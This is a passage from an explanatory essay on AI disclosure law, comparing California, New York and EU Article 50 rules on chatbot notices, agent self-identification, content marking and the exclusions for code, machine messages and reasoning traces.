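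As AI voices and writing become more human-like, California's test will cover more cases and become harder to apply. A caller who hears a natural voice may well believe it belongs to a person, but someone who has downloaded an app advertised as an AI companion knows it is AI, however natural the voice. Two users of the same system could therefore have different expectations, and a court would have to decide which of them was the reasonable person. New York's operators don't face this problem, because their duty doesn't depend on how well the machine imitates people.

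Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, thinks New York's notice is useful even if nearly everyone already knows they are talking to a chatbot. He told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that "you start to treat it like it is a human" anyway, and he believes the reminder interrupts a growing emotional attachment. That is plausible but unproven. The British experiment found that an AI label did not make people feel less warmly towards the chatbot, but it covered one short conversation about politics, not months with a companion.

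The EU's rule falls between the two, since a notice is the default and the provider has to justify leaving it out. The European Commission also wants systems to identify themselves whenever someone asks what they are or seems confused about it. A vague word such as "assistant" does not count as a notice.

Customer service often mixes AI and human replies. The European Commission requires disclosure for the AI's replies, unless human staff, acting as the customer's main contact, properly review and send them. Having an employee available to step in doesn't remove this duty. As with newspaper text, no notice is needed when a person takes responsibility for the words.

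### Agents that act for someone

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as holding conversations. It might negotiate a repair, buy a train ticket or phone a restaurant to book a table. The European Commission expects an agent that deals with people to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for.

The restaurant needs the second piece of information at least as much as the first, because it has to know whose booking it is and whom to contact if nobody turns up. Under the Commission's approach to marks, by contrast, a mark should not identify the person who used a generator. The difference is that a booking made by an agent commits someone to something, unlike an anonymous picture.

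Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI system. The duty to name the person behind the agent comes only from the Guidelines, and a court might find that it goes beyond the Act. The European Commission justifies this duty by the need for transparency about who delegated authority and who is accountable for the results.

A provider often cannot know in advance whether an agent will interact with a person or with software. An email to a company's general address, for example, might be read by a clerk or by another program. The provider should therefore build the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. In an email, a line at the top would be enough, and it does no harm if only software reads it.

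Agents should also identify themselves to the people who instruct them, at the start of each interaction and at important steps such as authorising a purchase or reporting a result. This also applies when an agent relies on another agent's output. Otherwise, someone approving a hotel booking might wrongly assume that a human travel agent checked the price.

A spoken claim to act for someone is easy to fake. The European Commission therefore suggests verifiable credentials, such as those in the EU's digital identity wallets, which could confirm an agent's identity and authority. A bank would need that much proof before making a transfer, but a restaurant probably wouldn't need it to book a table.

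### Code, machine messages and reasoning

Much of what an agent produces is not meant for readers, and the European Commission leaves such output out of the marking duty.

Source code is the largest exclusion. It covers configuration files, database queries and even code comments, which are written in ordinary language. People judge a program by running it, testing it and reading it for mistakes, not by whether it appears to be human work. Code is also hard to watermark, because a programming language gives a model far fewer choices between words. For example, replacing a comma with a semicolon can stop a program from working.

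The origin of code can still matter to a company that has to find a security flaw or settle who owns a program. A record of who approved each change would help more than a watermark, since it identifies someone who can explain or repair the code.

Messages between machines need no mark if software processes them automatically and no person sees them. For example, no person is deceived when a travel agent program asks an airline's system for prices. If the program then writes a summary for the traveller, that summary is content for a person and must be marked if it is long enough. Once the summary is marked, the earlier messages don't need marks.

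The European Commission treats an agent's reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes while working on a task, in the same way. This is sensible while the reasoning stays inside the system, but less so if a product displays it, because people then read it like any other text. Even then, users who already know they are dealing with an AI would gain little from a separate mark on its reasoning.

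### Which outputs need a mark, a label or a responsible person

The choice of safeguard for each of these outputs should depend on what someone could wrongly rely on. A mark helps when people may later need to check where an item came from, and a label helps when they might otherwise believe something false as soon as they see it. When people rely on a claim or promise, they need someone to be accountable for it.

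| Output | Most useful measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI picture or recording | Mark and label | People may take it as evidence |
| AI-drawn dragon | Mark | Nobody mistakes it for a real animal, but its origin may matter later |
| Unreviewed AI article on public affairs | Label, plus a mark if it is long enough | Nobody has checked the claims |
| Reviewed AI article | Named responsible publisher | Readers rely on the checking |
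| Conversation with a chatbot | Label at the start | The user may expect a person |
| Chatbot working for a campaign | Label, purpose and sponsor | Knowing that it is AI does not reveal its aim |
| Agent's call, email or purchase | Label and the name of whoever it acts for | Someone has to honour the agreement |
| Source code | Usually nothing, or a record of who approved it | People can test the code |
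| Messages between machines | Nothing | No person relies on them directly |

Naming a responsible person is the most useful measure for text, because it still works after someone copies, translates or rewrites the words. It also depends most on the publisher's honesty. An anonymous website can invent an editor as easily as it can omit a label, and readers are unlikely to contact the editor to check. Authorities could check that the named person exists and accepts responsibility, which is simpler than proving how a paragraph was written. If nobody can trace the site, the text itself offers little other evidence.
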